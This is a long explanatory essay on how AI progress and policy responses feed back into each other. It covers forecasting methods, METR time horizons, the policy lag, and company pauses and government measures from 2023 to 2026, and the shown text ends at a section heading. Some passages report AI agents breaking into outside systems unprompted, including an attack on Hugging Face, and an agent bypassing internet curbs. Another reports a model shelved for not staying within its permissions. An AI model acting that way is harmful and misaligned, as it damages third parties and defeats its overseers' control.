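# AI progress and policy response: the feedback between them, and whether forecasts should model it

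## What does it mean for policy to be inside or outside a forecast?

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI systems will reach particular levels of ability. Forecasters usually start with how quickly models have improved, how much computing power companies are buying, and how much research they are doing. But governments and AI companies sometimes react to AI progress, and their reactions can change how soon the next models arrive. A forecaster can include those reactions or leave them out, and readers often cannot tell which.

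In a hypothetical case, a company releases a model that can break into well-defended computer networks. This alarms officials, and some months later the government limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. The limit delays the company's next model until autumn, although the trend in its earlier releases pointed to spring. A forecaster who extended that trend would get the date wrong, even with a perfect understanding of the technology.

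### Two arrows

The loop in that case has two arrows:

AI progress → policy response → later AI progress

A *policy response* is a measure that someone takes because of AI progress or its effects. It can be a government measure, such as a statute, or self-restraint by a company, such as a decision to hold back a model. Feedback requires progress to affect policy and policy to affect progress, and either link can fail on its own. Officials may not respond to a striking new model, or they may pass a law that doesn't affect progress because companies can obey it without changing any training runs.

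Feedback is *damping* when a response slows the progress that caused it. Examples are the training limit and *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI without stopping it. Feedback is *reinforcing* when the response speeds that progress up, as when a government sees a rival's new model, fears losing a race, and pays for data centres. One model can set off both kinds of response at once, in different governments or in different ministries of the same government, so a forecaster who knows only that a response is coming can't tell whether to move the date earlier or later.

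Neither kind acts immediately. The *policy lag* is the time from a capability gain to the moment a measure affects development. It includes the time people need to notice the gain, argue about it, write the measure and bring it into force, plus the time before the measure affects a training run that would otherwise have gone ahead.

### Inside and outside

Economists call policy *exogenous* to a forecast, or outside it, when the forecaster takes policy as given whatever AI does. They call it *endogenous*, or inside the forecast, when the forecaster works it out from the AI progress that the same forecast predicts.

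Policy is exogenous to a forecast if the forecaster's assumptions about it stay the same however fast AI progresses. Those assumptions can include a law that takes effect on a known date, or a constant 10% chance each year of a moratorium. If test results are much better than expected, a forecaster who treats policy as exogenous only moves the predicted date earlier. One who treats it as endogenous also updates the expected policy response. Under damping feedback, the better results cause alarm and regulation sooner, so the date moves by less than it would with exogenous policy. Under reinforcing feedback, it moves by more.

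Forecasts also differ in the question they answer. People usually forecast the date of a *milestone*, a defined level of AI capability, such as a system that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. A *fixed-policy forecast* estimates when the milestone would arrive if policy held to a stated course, such as no slowdown. An *all-things-considered forecast* estimates when it will arrive, taking into account every cause, including policy.

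Some made-up numbers show how the two relate. A forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody slows AI development, and a 20% chance if governments impose strict limits. She thinks strict limits have a one-in-four chance, and for simplicity ignores every other course. Her fixed-policy forecast, for no slowdown, is 60%. Her all-things-considered forecast is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

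Both figures reflect the same beliefs of hers, but if one colleague quotes the 60% and another the 50%, they may well think they disagree about AI. An all-things-considered forecast has to include policy, and it can do so in two ways. The one-in-four could be a flat guess, which would make policy exogenous, or it could come from her own predictions about how capable and alarming the models will be by then.

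### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast AI is to choose a measure, plot past models on it and extend the line. Two measures dominate.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, publishes the *time horizon*, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success for a task that takes a human time *t*. In outline:

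P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The exponent β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length *t* at which the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%. A time horizon measures difficulty, mostly on self-contained technical tasks that a computer can mark, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do whatever a person can do in two hours. Nor does it necessarily work alone for two hours, since agents typically finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

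On this scale, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) puts GPT-3.5 at about 30 seconds, GPT-4 (March 2023) at 4 minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 3 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at 12 hours. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so the current value for the strongest models is uncertain. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that values had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an account by MIT Technology Review, gives a more recent doubling time of four months.

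METR extended the test in November 2026 with far longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. According to Newsroom America's summary, some capabilities kept growing exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

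The other measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5 scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best. Epoch AI calculated in September that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models of September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without that feature. The latest score is above that trend. The score rose by about 19 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is a single data point.

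The two measures give similar results, as expected, since both rest on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, close to the four months above. If a policy takes a year to affect development, the horizon will have doubled about three times by then, and officials will have written the policy for models that could only do tasks about one-eighth as long as current models can.

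There are also reasons unrelated to policy to distrust the straight line. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what models can do. On real work inside AI companies, he finds 80% success only for tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. If he is right, a forecaster who uses benchmark scores to predict when officials will become alarmed may expect it too early, because officials mostly see what AI does outside the tests.

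A trend line has no explicit term for policy, but any subsidies, export rules and company caution at work while the past models appeared have already affected its slope. Extending the line therefore assumes that policy will keep affecting progress about as much as it did, not that there will be no policy. It also can't predict a change in the trend. METR explains that it does not fit a curve that levels off because the data show no levelling yet, and tiny differences in the early part of such a curve produce very different ceilings. The same problem would apply to a bend caused by a new law.

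METR's page covers public models, so if a company finishes a model and keeps it in-house for six months out of caution, the plotted line flattens even though the technology is still advancing. Forecasters have to specify whether a system meets a milestone when it exists or when it goes on sale, because some policy responses delay only the sale.

### Modelling the inputs

A forecaster can model the inputs to AI progress instead of extending the trend in its output. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists coding agents, data, human labour and computing power as inputs to AI research. The modeller estimates how fast each grows and how much progress each produces. Bogaart and colleagues report, for instance, that the amount of new AI computing capacity coming online each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* separates the contribution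 of software from that of computing power, and finds that better software cuts the computing power needed to reach the same capability around sixfold each year.

A modeller can represent a limit on training by changing the computing term, or public research funding by changing the labour term, and then run the model again. Policy is still exogenous in this case, because the modeller chose it. To make it endogenous, she needs one more equation that makes policy, and therefore the model's inputs, depend on the model's output.

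Many such models already contain a different loop, which can look like the policy one. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how it would speed up. A company would hand much of its coding and experiments to its AI, the next model would arrive sooner and do still more of the work, and the one after that would arrive sooner again. Some writers use the term only for the extreme case, including The Indian Express, which defines it in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) as a system designing its own successor without any human intervention. There are signs of the milder form. The Indian Express reports that METR investigated Anthropic's internal research and estimated that the company's scores on its own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times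 as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

No official takes part in that loop, so it is not a policy response. It still matters for policy response, because the faster the loop runs, the more AI progress occurs during a given policy lag.

### Asking people

The remaining method is to ask experts or practised forecasters for a date or a probability. Their answers depend partly on what each of them assumes about policy. One respondent may answer 2045 because she expects a treaty, while another may answer 2032 without considering governments at all. Unless the question tells everyone what to assume, the median of such answers is neither a fixed-policy forecast nor an all-things-considered one. A survey can easily fix this by asking for one date on the condition that no government slows development and another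 with no condition.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Suppose that in the invented case from the beginning, the ECI is at 174 and rises 14 points a year, so it would reach a milestone at 188 in one year. Today's models alarm officials, and after a policy lag of six months, the limit on training halves the rate of growth. The index is at 181 when the limit takes effect and needs another year to gain the last seven points, so it reaches the milestone after eighteen months. If officials instead respond with public money that raises growth to 21 points a year after the same lag, the last seven points take four months and the index reaches the milestone after ten months.

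The arithmetic is easy once somebody supplies the lag and the new rate. People who disagree about whether forecasts should "account for policy" are often talking about different parts of the forecasting process.

To show that the feedback exists, we need evidence that AI progress has led governments and companies to act, and that their actions have changed the pace of development enough to matter.

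A policy response might be real and large but still impossible to predict, if it depends on which accident happens first or who holds office that year. In the example, a forecaster could be certain that officials will act and have no idea whether the answer is ten months or eighteen.

Whether a forecast should include the policy response depends partly on what the forecast is for. A minister who wants to know what will happen if she does nothing needs a forecast that holds policy fixed, however well someone could predict her decision. A pension fund deciding what to buy needs a best guess about what will actually happen, including any policy response. Even if the response can't be predicted, that doesn't settle whether to include it, because leaving it out of an all-things-considered forecast amounts to estimating its effect as zero.

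## How does progress in AI lead to a policy response?

Before AI progress can lead to a government measure, people outside the company that developed the model have to learn of a new capability or a harm, and enough of them have to care. Officials then have to make time for the subject and agree on what to do, and somebody has to enforce it. A company can restrain itself in fewer steps, because the people who first see what a model can do work for the people who decide whether to train the next one.

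Each step in this chain adds delay and another chance for the response to fail. If each of five steps had an independent 70% chance of success, only about 17% of alarming developments (0.7⁵) would lead to an enforced measure. These numbers are invented, and real steps aren't independent, since an event shocking enough to get voters' attention will probably get a committee's too. But the example shows how a country can worry a great deal about AI and still have few binding rules for it.

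### From a new capability to an enforced rule

Companies usually know what a model can do before they release it, so officials start late. Even after release, what officials can see depends on how many people use AI as well as on how good it is. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, pointed out that the flaws of early chatbots had little practical effect because hardly anyone depended on them. In the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits of AI developers, argues that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their reasons for acting are harder to understand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe one attempt to inform officials faster. House members from both parties have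 founded a caucus that will draw on contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to investigate the causes of AI incidents and report to Congress.

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll from the November elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That question combined AI with data centres, however, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. People can see data centres and blame them for their electricity bills, but training runs are invisible to anyone outside the company. Strong public pressure can therefore target something other than the pace of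 model development, although fewer data centres would eventually leave companies with less computing power for training.

Once AI has Congress's attention, a committee still has to make time for it, and committees compete over who handles which subjects. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House in January 2027, had left open the idea of a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. AI issues also compete with each other. In November, a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia and China took up much of Congress's attention to AI, and it strengthened the push for tighter export controls on chips, not for rules on AI models.

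Legislators may agree that something must be done about AI but disagree on what to do. Proposals before Congress include federal safety standards, continuous outside evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". The Associated Press found no clear consensus on which of them could become law, or on whether a federal law should override state laws. One Democrat may go ahead with a stricter version of a frontier AI bill without the Republican who co-wrote the original.

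Companies also draft bills. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, who objects that Anthropic has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. A top Anthropic lobbyist later promised to revise the draft, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

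Legislators can also get a bill through this step by removing the parts that would slow AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's legislative framework of March 2026, which covers child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and teaching people to use AI. Congress could write a good law on those subjects without changing the pace of model development.

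Somebody then has to enforce the measure. The Biden administration set up a US AI Safety Institute to test models, and the government has since renamed it twice. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), another law-firm briefing, lawmakers are likely to ask how recent changes of leadership and staff have affected the institute's capacity and independence. Companies can also fall short of their voluntary promises at this step. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators working inside the company the same access as an employee. The newsletter writer thezvi judges that they have done good things but haven't given full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

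### What happens during the lag

AI keeps changing while people work through these steps. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows during a lag of *L* months by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*).

Over a 24-month lag, METR's time horizon would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months, its long-run rate, and 64-fold if it doubled every four months, its more recent rate.

Faster doubling puts slow institutions at the greatest disadvantage. In one month, the horizon grows by about 10% at the slower rate and 19% at the faster one, a difference that hardly matters to a company that can stop a training run within a month. But if rule-makers take 24 months to respond, the horizon will be almost six times as long at the faster rate as at the slower one.

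How much a lag matters also depends on the rule. A statute that lists dangerous abilities is soon outdated, while one that requires companies to test every new model before they use it stays relevant longer because it applies to each new model.

The lag determines which responses can matter to a forecast. A law that takes 24 months to affect training can't delay a milestone that is 18 months away, unless companies change their plans in anticipation. For near milestones, only quick responses matter, and most of those come from companies or from presidents acting alone.

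### Long quiet, then sudden change

Political scientists studied how problems reach the policy agenda long before AI became one of those problems. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is about *focusing events*, which are sudden, fairly rare events that cause or could cause harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Officials and industry therefore lose their usual head start in defining the problem. The wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in March 1989 is a standard example. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s without passing a comprehensive law, and one became law about 17 months after the wreck. Birkland also stressed that an event needs organised people ready to use it. He found more such people working on earthquakes, where engineers and scientists had long pressed for safer building, than on hurricanes.

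In 2026 AI agents from several companies broke into outside organisations' systems that nobody had asked them to attack. These incidents were sudden and alarming, and organised groups were ready to use them, but the visible damage was small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), concedes that the worst of them, the July attack by OpenAI agents on the software platform Hugging Face, is easy to dismiss because it hurt no one and cost little. On Birkland's account, the incidents look like weak focusing events, more likely to move specialists than voters.

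In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that governments leave subjects alone for long periods because attention is scarce. Legislators can deal with only a few subjects at once, so they leave the rest to small circles of specialists in a committee, an agency and the industry, who tend to share a view of the subject and make few changes. That arrangement can collapse quickly when critics spread a different view or take the subject to another venue, such as a court or a state legislature. One of their main cases is American nuclear power, which went from a favoured industry to a bitterly contested one within about a decade.

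American AI policy at the end of 2026 shows some of the same signs. Committee leaders are disputing which committees have jurisdiction over AI. Democrats have taken full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. Phil Aroneanu told the Associated Press that once the "let it rip" position breaks, it will "break dramatically", though he runs a group that campaigns to halt all frontier AI development and so has an interest in saying this. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, years of federal inaction are weak evidence that inaction will continue, and a forecaster who assumes regulation rises smoothly with capability will probably predict too much new regulation in most years and too little in a few.

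Christopher Wlezien's *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) deals with what the public does after policy changes. In his account, people compare the policy they want with the policy they have, and their demand for more is the difference:

*R* = *P\** − *P*

Here *P\** is the level of policy people prefer, *P* is the level they think they have, and *R* is their demand for more. Wlezien found that when public spending in the United States went up, people's demand for further increases went down.

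Under Wlezien's mechanism, new AI capabilities raise *P\**, so demand builds for as long as governments do nothing. When a government acts, *P* rises and demand falls, whether or not the measure slows AI. A law that doesn't affect training could therefore remove the pressure for one that does. The mechanism depends on the public noticing policy, which it may not do on a subject this technical. Respondents to the polls above were asked about the pace of AI in September and about what had decided their votes in November, so the polls can't test the mechanism or show whether the White House accord that companies signed in between eased public concern.

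All of this depends on people continuing to notice new developments in AI. Leicht argues that a plateau in progress would make policymakers complacent. With few new harms to point to, support for rules would fall, industry would push for fewer guardrails to restart progress, and people who had warned about AI would lose credibility. Meanwhile, computing power would keep getting cheaper, and more people would build AI into their work. When progress resumed, it could be explosive, and officials would have lost interest by then. Leicht proposes giving regulators expertise and tools before they need them, which should also shorten the lag in policy response.

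He wrote this in August 2024, and there has been no long plateau since then to test his argument. It implies that damping feedback could partly undo itself, because a successful slowdown looks much like a plateau from the outside. If companies hold back and no striking model appears for a year, the alarm that made the slowdown possible may fade.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

Each lag in this table is the time from the most likely trigger to the date a government measure took effect, or to the date a company decision or voluntary accord was announced. Choosing the trigger is partly a matter of judgement because most responses have several causes.

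| Likely trigger | Response | Lag | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | US reporting rule, first reports due January 2024 | 14 months | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | 32 months | In force |
| OpenAI's discovery in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI pauses part of its training, announced 18 August | About a month | Largest planned run restarted on 28 August |
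| Further incident at OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | 5 days at most | OpenAI also shelved a release planned for October |
| Incidents of summer 2026 | White House accord, 29 September | About 10 weeks | Voluntary |
| Faster AI progress since about summer 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model, announced 30 November | About 5 months | Training due to start in January 2027 |

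An executive order shortens the lag between AI progress and a policy response, but it is easy to reverse. President Biden's order of October 2023 required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government about its plans, security and safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much computing power at the time, so the rule, unusually, came before the technology it covered. The rule only required reporting, so a company could comply without slowing down. It also rested on presidential authority alone, which meant the next president could cancel it. Trump did so on his first day in office, after about a year of reporting.

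The European Union took longer to act, and its rules for general-purpose models have lasted. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific duties for the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Legislators added them during the negotiations, reached a deal in December 2023 and set the duties to begin in August 2025. In the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, before the duties began, the time horizon of OpenAI's best model rose 45-fold by Lee's figures. Developers must document their models, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. As with the American order, developers can comply without slowing their training.

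Most of the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, were to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amending law took effect that postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission said it proposed the postponement because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. The duties fall mostly on uses of AI, so the postponement probably has little effect on how quickly the best models improve, but it shows that a government can loosen its rules while AI is advancing quickly.

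### Companies that slowed down, and companies that didn't

Companies can respond within days and reverse their decisions just as easily. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. That promise was unusual because it fixed a response before anyone knew how strong the competition would be. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A forecaster who had relied on the original promise would have expected damping feedback from Anthropic even without such a lead.

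Although OpenAI had earlier put less emphasis on pausing, it went on to pause more. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that after the July attack it began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, though accounts of the cause differ. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), follows OpenAI's own report and attributes the pause to an incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to events over the summer.

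OpenAI then shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions. The company responded to a test result before the public had anything to notice. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) relays OpenAI's complaint that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Both problems give a company reason to make its next pause shorter.

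*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, and no credible concern about one, prompted the decision. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better *alignment*, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continues, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones.

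By his own account, Amodei was responding to capability itself. In his September essay, he gave two reasons for pacing. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a stronger group of agents might do. So the July incident probably contributed indirectly to the November delay, though it didn't trigger it.

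The same essay suggests that some of the industry's long lag was deliberate. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about making strong ones safe. If others in the industry agree with him, they would wait for stronger models before showing restraint, and a forecaster shouldn't read the lack of restraint in earlier years as unwillingness.

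Critics judge Anthropic's record more harshly. Bullock thinks its lobbying fits a company that wants to race ahead with as little oversight as possible. Others suspect it of seeking rules that would burden its competitors. The announcement also came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. None of this changes when pretraining starts, but it does affect how much one should expect from the next announcement. Within nine months, the company abandoned a written promise to pause and then delayed a model when nothing required it to.

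Google drew a different conclusion from similar facts. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, attributes the recent leap in his company's models to AI models that help build their successors. Amodei gives the same development as his first reason to slow down. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu considers being at the frontier "priority zero", though he also says people will keep oversight of the process. Google released four new Gemini models within a few months, and its parent company expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects. Nothing suggests that Google sped up because its rivals had paused, but their pauses gave it time to catch up.

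In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood in the industry to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler acknowledged that the comparison was flawed because racing drivers all obey the flag, whereas the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

### Governments that pushed the other way

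Governments have also responded to AI progress by trying to speed it up. Three days after Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he signed his own order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. At the White House that same week, several companies announced a data-centre project that they said would cost up to $500 billion. Three weeks later, the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. If the American project prompted the European plan, the lag was far shorter than for any of the binding rules above, although announcing funding is only an early step towards a working data centre.

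The Republican-led Congress of 2025 and 2026 largely promoted AI development and declined to restrict it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back because he regards it as critical to global competition and to the stock market. More capable AI strengthens both reasons, so it can make him more resistant to restrictions as well as alarm his opponents.

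On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would permanently ban AI systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

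Six days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord. Under it, companies submit to internal and external safety audits, but nobody can enforce it. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that Washington would respond to the summer's incidents by the end of September and still have been wrong about nearly everything that matters for the pace of AI progress.

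TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December and intends to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027. That Congress will be more receptive, with Democrats holding at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44. Democrats plan many bills on AI and data centres, and some Republicans have joined them in proposals to slow development. Purser sees "real dealmaking potential".

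However, any AI law will still have to survive President Trump's veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Londono hopes that this will keep regulation light. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, an override would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Without those votes, supporters of a law that slows AI would have to wait for the next president, who takes office in January 2029, unless Trump changed his mind or the bill became part of something he wanted to sign. In the 24 months between the new Congress's first meeting and that date, the time horizon would grow 11-fold at the slower doubling rate and 64-fold at the faster one.

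## How much can a policy response change the pace of AI?

Even a measure that arrives in time changes the pace of AI only if it restricts something that progress depends on. A cap on computing power limits the chips a company can use for training and experiments. A waiting period limits the work a new model can do on its successor. A release delay limits what customers and rivals can get, but doesn't restrict research. Export controls limit computing power in other countries.

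Each of these measures leaves some inputs free to grow. Researchers often combine two of the inputs into *effective computing power*:

*E* = *C* × *A*

Let *C* be the number of operations a company uses to train a model, *A* the efficiency of its methods, and *E* the product of the two. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of *E*, so each equal gain in capability requires multiplying *E* by about the same factor. If *C* grows fourfold a year and *A* threefold, *E* grows 12-fold. If a government then froze *C* while *A* kept growing at the same rate, progress would continue at ln 3 / ln 12, or 44%, of its previous speed. With the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Epoch AI estimated, it would continue at 56%.

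A complete freeze on computing power would roughly halve the pace of AI progress if methods kept improving at the old rate. Researchers disagree about whether methods would keep improving that fast during a freeze.

### Caps on computing power

Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a cap might slow *A* as well as *C*. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) used past research to estimate this effect. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, two of the best models with openly published designs. For each innovation, he read the original paper, added up the operations in its experiments and worked out how fast the hardware was. He then counted how many innovations would have fitted under various caps.

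A cap at the number of operations that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out only about half of the advances in AI methods that Barnett examined. A limit of eight H100s, an Nvidia chip that large AI companies buy by the thousand, would also have ruled out only about half. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of experiments on a single machine with eight older chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. He thinks giving up some speed for safety is probably worth it, so he had no obvious reason to understate what caps can do.

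AI innovations are taking more computation to develop. Excluding those that needed almost no operations, the number of operations behind each one grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and a cap near that level might slow progress. That cap would still be far below the amount of hardware companies used to train the leading models in 2025.

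Some of the study's gaps make caps look weaker than they are. Barnett could count only published experiments that worked, and he left out most of the later tests of whether a method still works in a much larger model. Another gap makes caps look stronger than they are, because researchers under a cap would look for ways to use less compute that they had no reason to try before. Barnett also had no access to the private methods of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he didn't cover training done after pretraining.

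A bigger difficulty is that he counted every innovation equally, though half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. According to a 2025 paper described in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the vast majority of measured gains in pretraining efficiency came from a handful of methods that help more at larger scale. Such a method might double efficiency in a small training run and multiply it a thousandfold in a huge one. A team under a tight cap could invent the method, see little benefit and drop it.

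DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example of getting more from less compute. According to Epoch AI, its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But Epoch AI also found that the innovations DeepSeek benefited from most work best at large scale.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give computing power a much larger role than Barnett does. In their model, investment in computing power also produces better methods. METR's time horizon and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, from which they derive that growth in the horizon must be proportional to growth in computing power. If a government halved the growth rate of computing power, a doubling time of four months would become eight, and if it froze computing power, the horizon would stop growing. However, AI staff and spending also grew throughout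 those years, so the two steady trends aren't enough to establish that growth in computing power caused growth in the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues offer some experimental support, which they call limited.

Their model also rules out AI that keeps improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought examined this possibility in 2025 and considered it plausible. The first systems that could fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, although the fixed number of chips would limit experiments and each new model would still take time to train.

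Under a freeze, AI progress could therefore do anything from stop to run faster than it does now, depending mostly on how much of the research AI has taken over by then. For the next few model generations, a substantial slowdown seems the best guess. Barnett's result is about discovering methods, and a company with many new methods still can't train a model larger than the cap allows. Some slowing might also happen without any policy. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, expected cost and possibly hardware to limit the growth of computing power in the long run, and a forecaster shouldn't attribute that part of the slowdown to a cap.

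A government can also limit the share of a company's chips that the company may use to develop new models. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes several rules for the United States in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest would require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, which amounts to a pause. The group thinks the government could order this today with little setup time.

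A milder rule would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety research, so a company that used it to improve its models would also help its competitors. The group simulated the rule starting when AI fully automates software engineering, and assumed that the safety research would advance capability as much as devoting another 5% to capability would.

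Limiting a company to a fixed percentage of its computing power for new models works like a one-time cut. If a company now spends half of its computing power on new models, an effective limit of 10% would cut that amount fivefold. But if the company's total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the amount spent on new models would return to its original level in about 21 months. In the group's analysis, most of the extra time comes at relatively low levels of capability. The group would rather have it later, when AI is more dangerous and more useful for safety research. Ideally, it would limit risk directly, for example by requiring companies to keep the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. It admits that this would need more preparation and that a badly run government could abuse it.

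In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also favour moving resources away from the riskiest research, but only once automated AI research passes a threshold for severe risk. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

### Waiting periods

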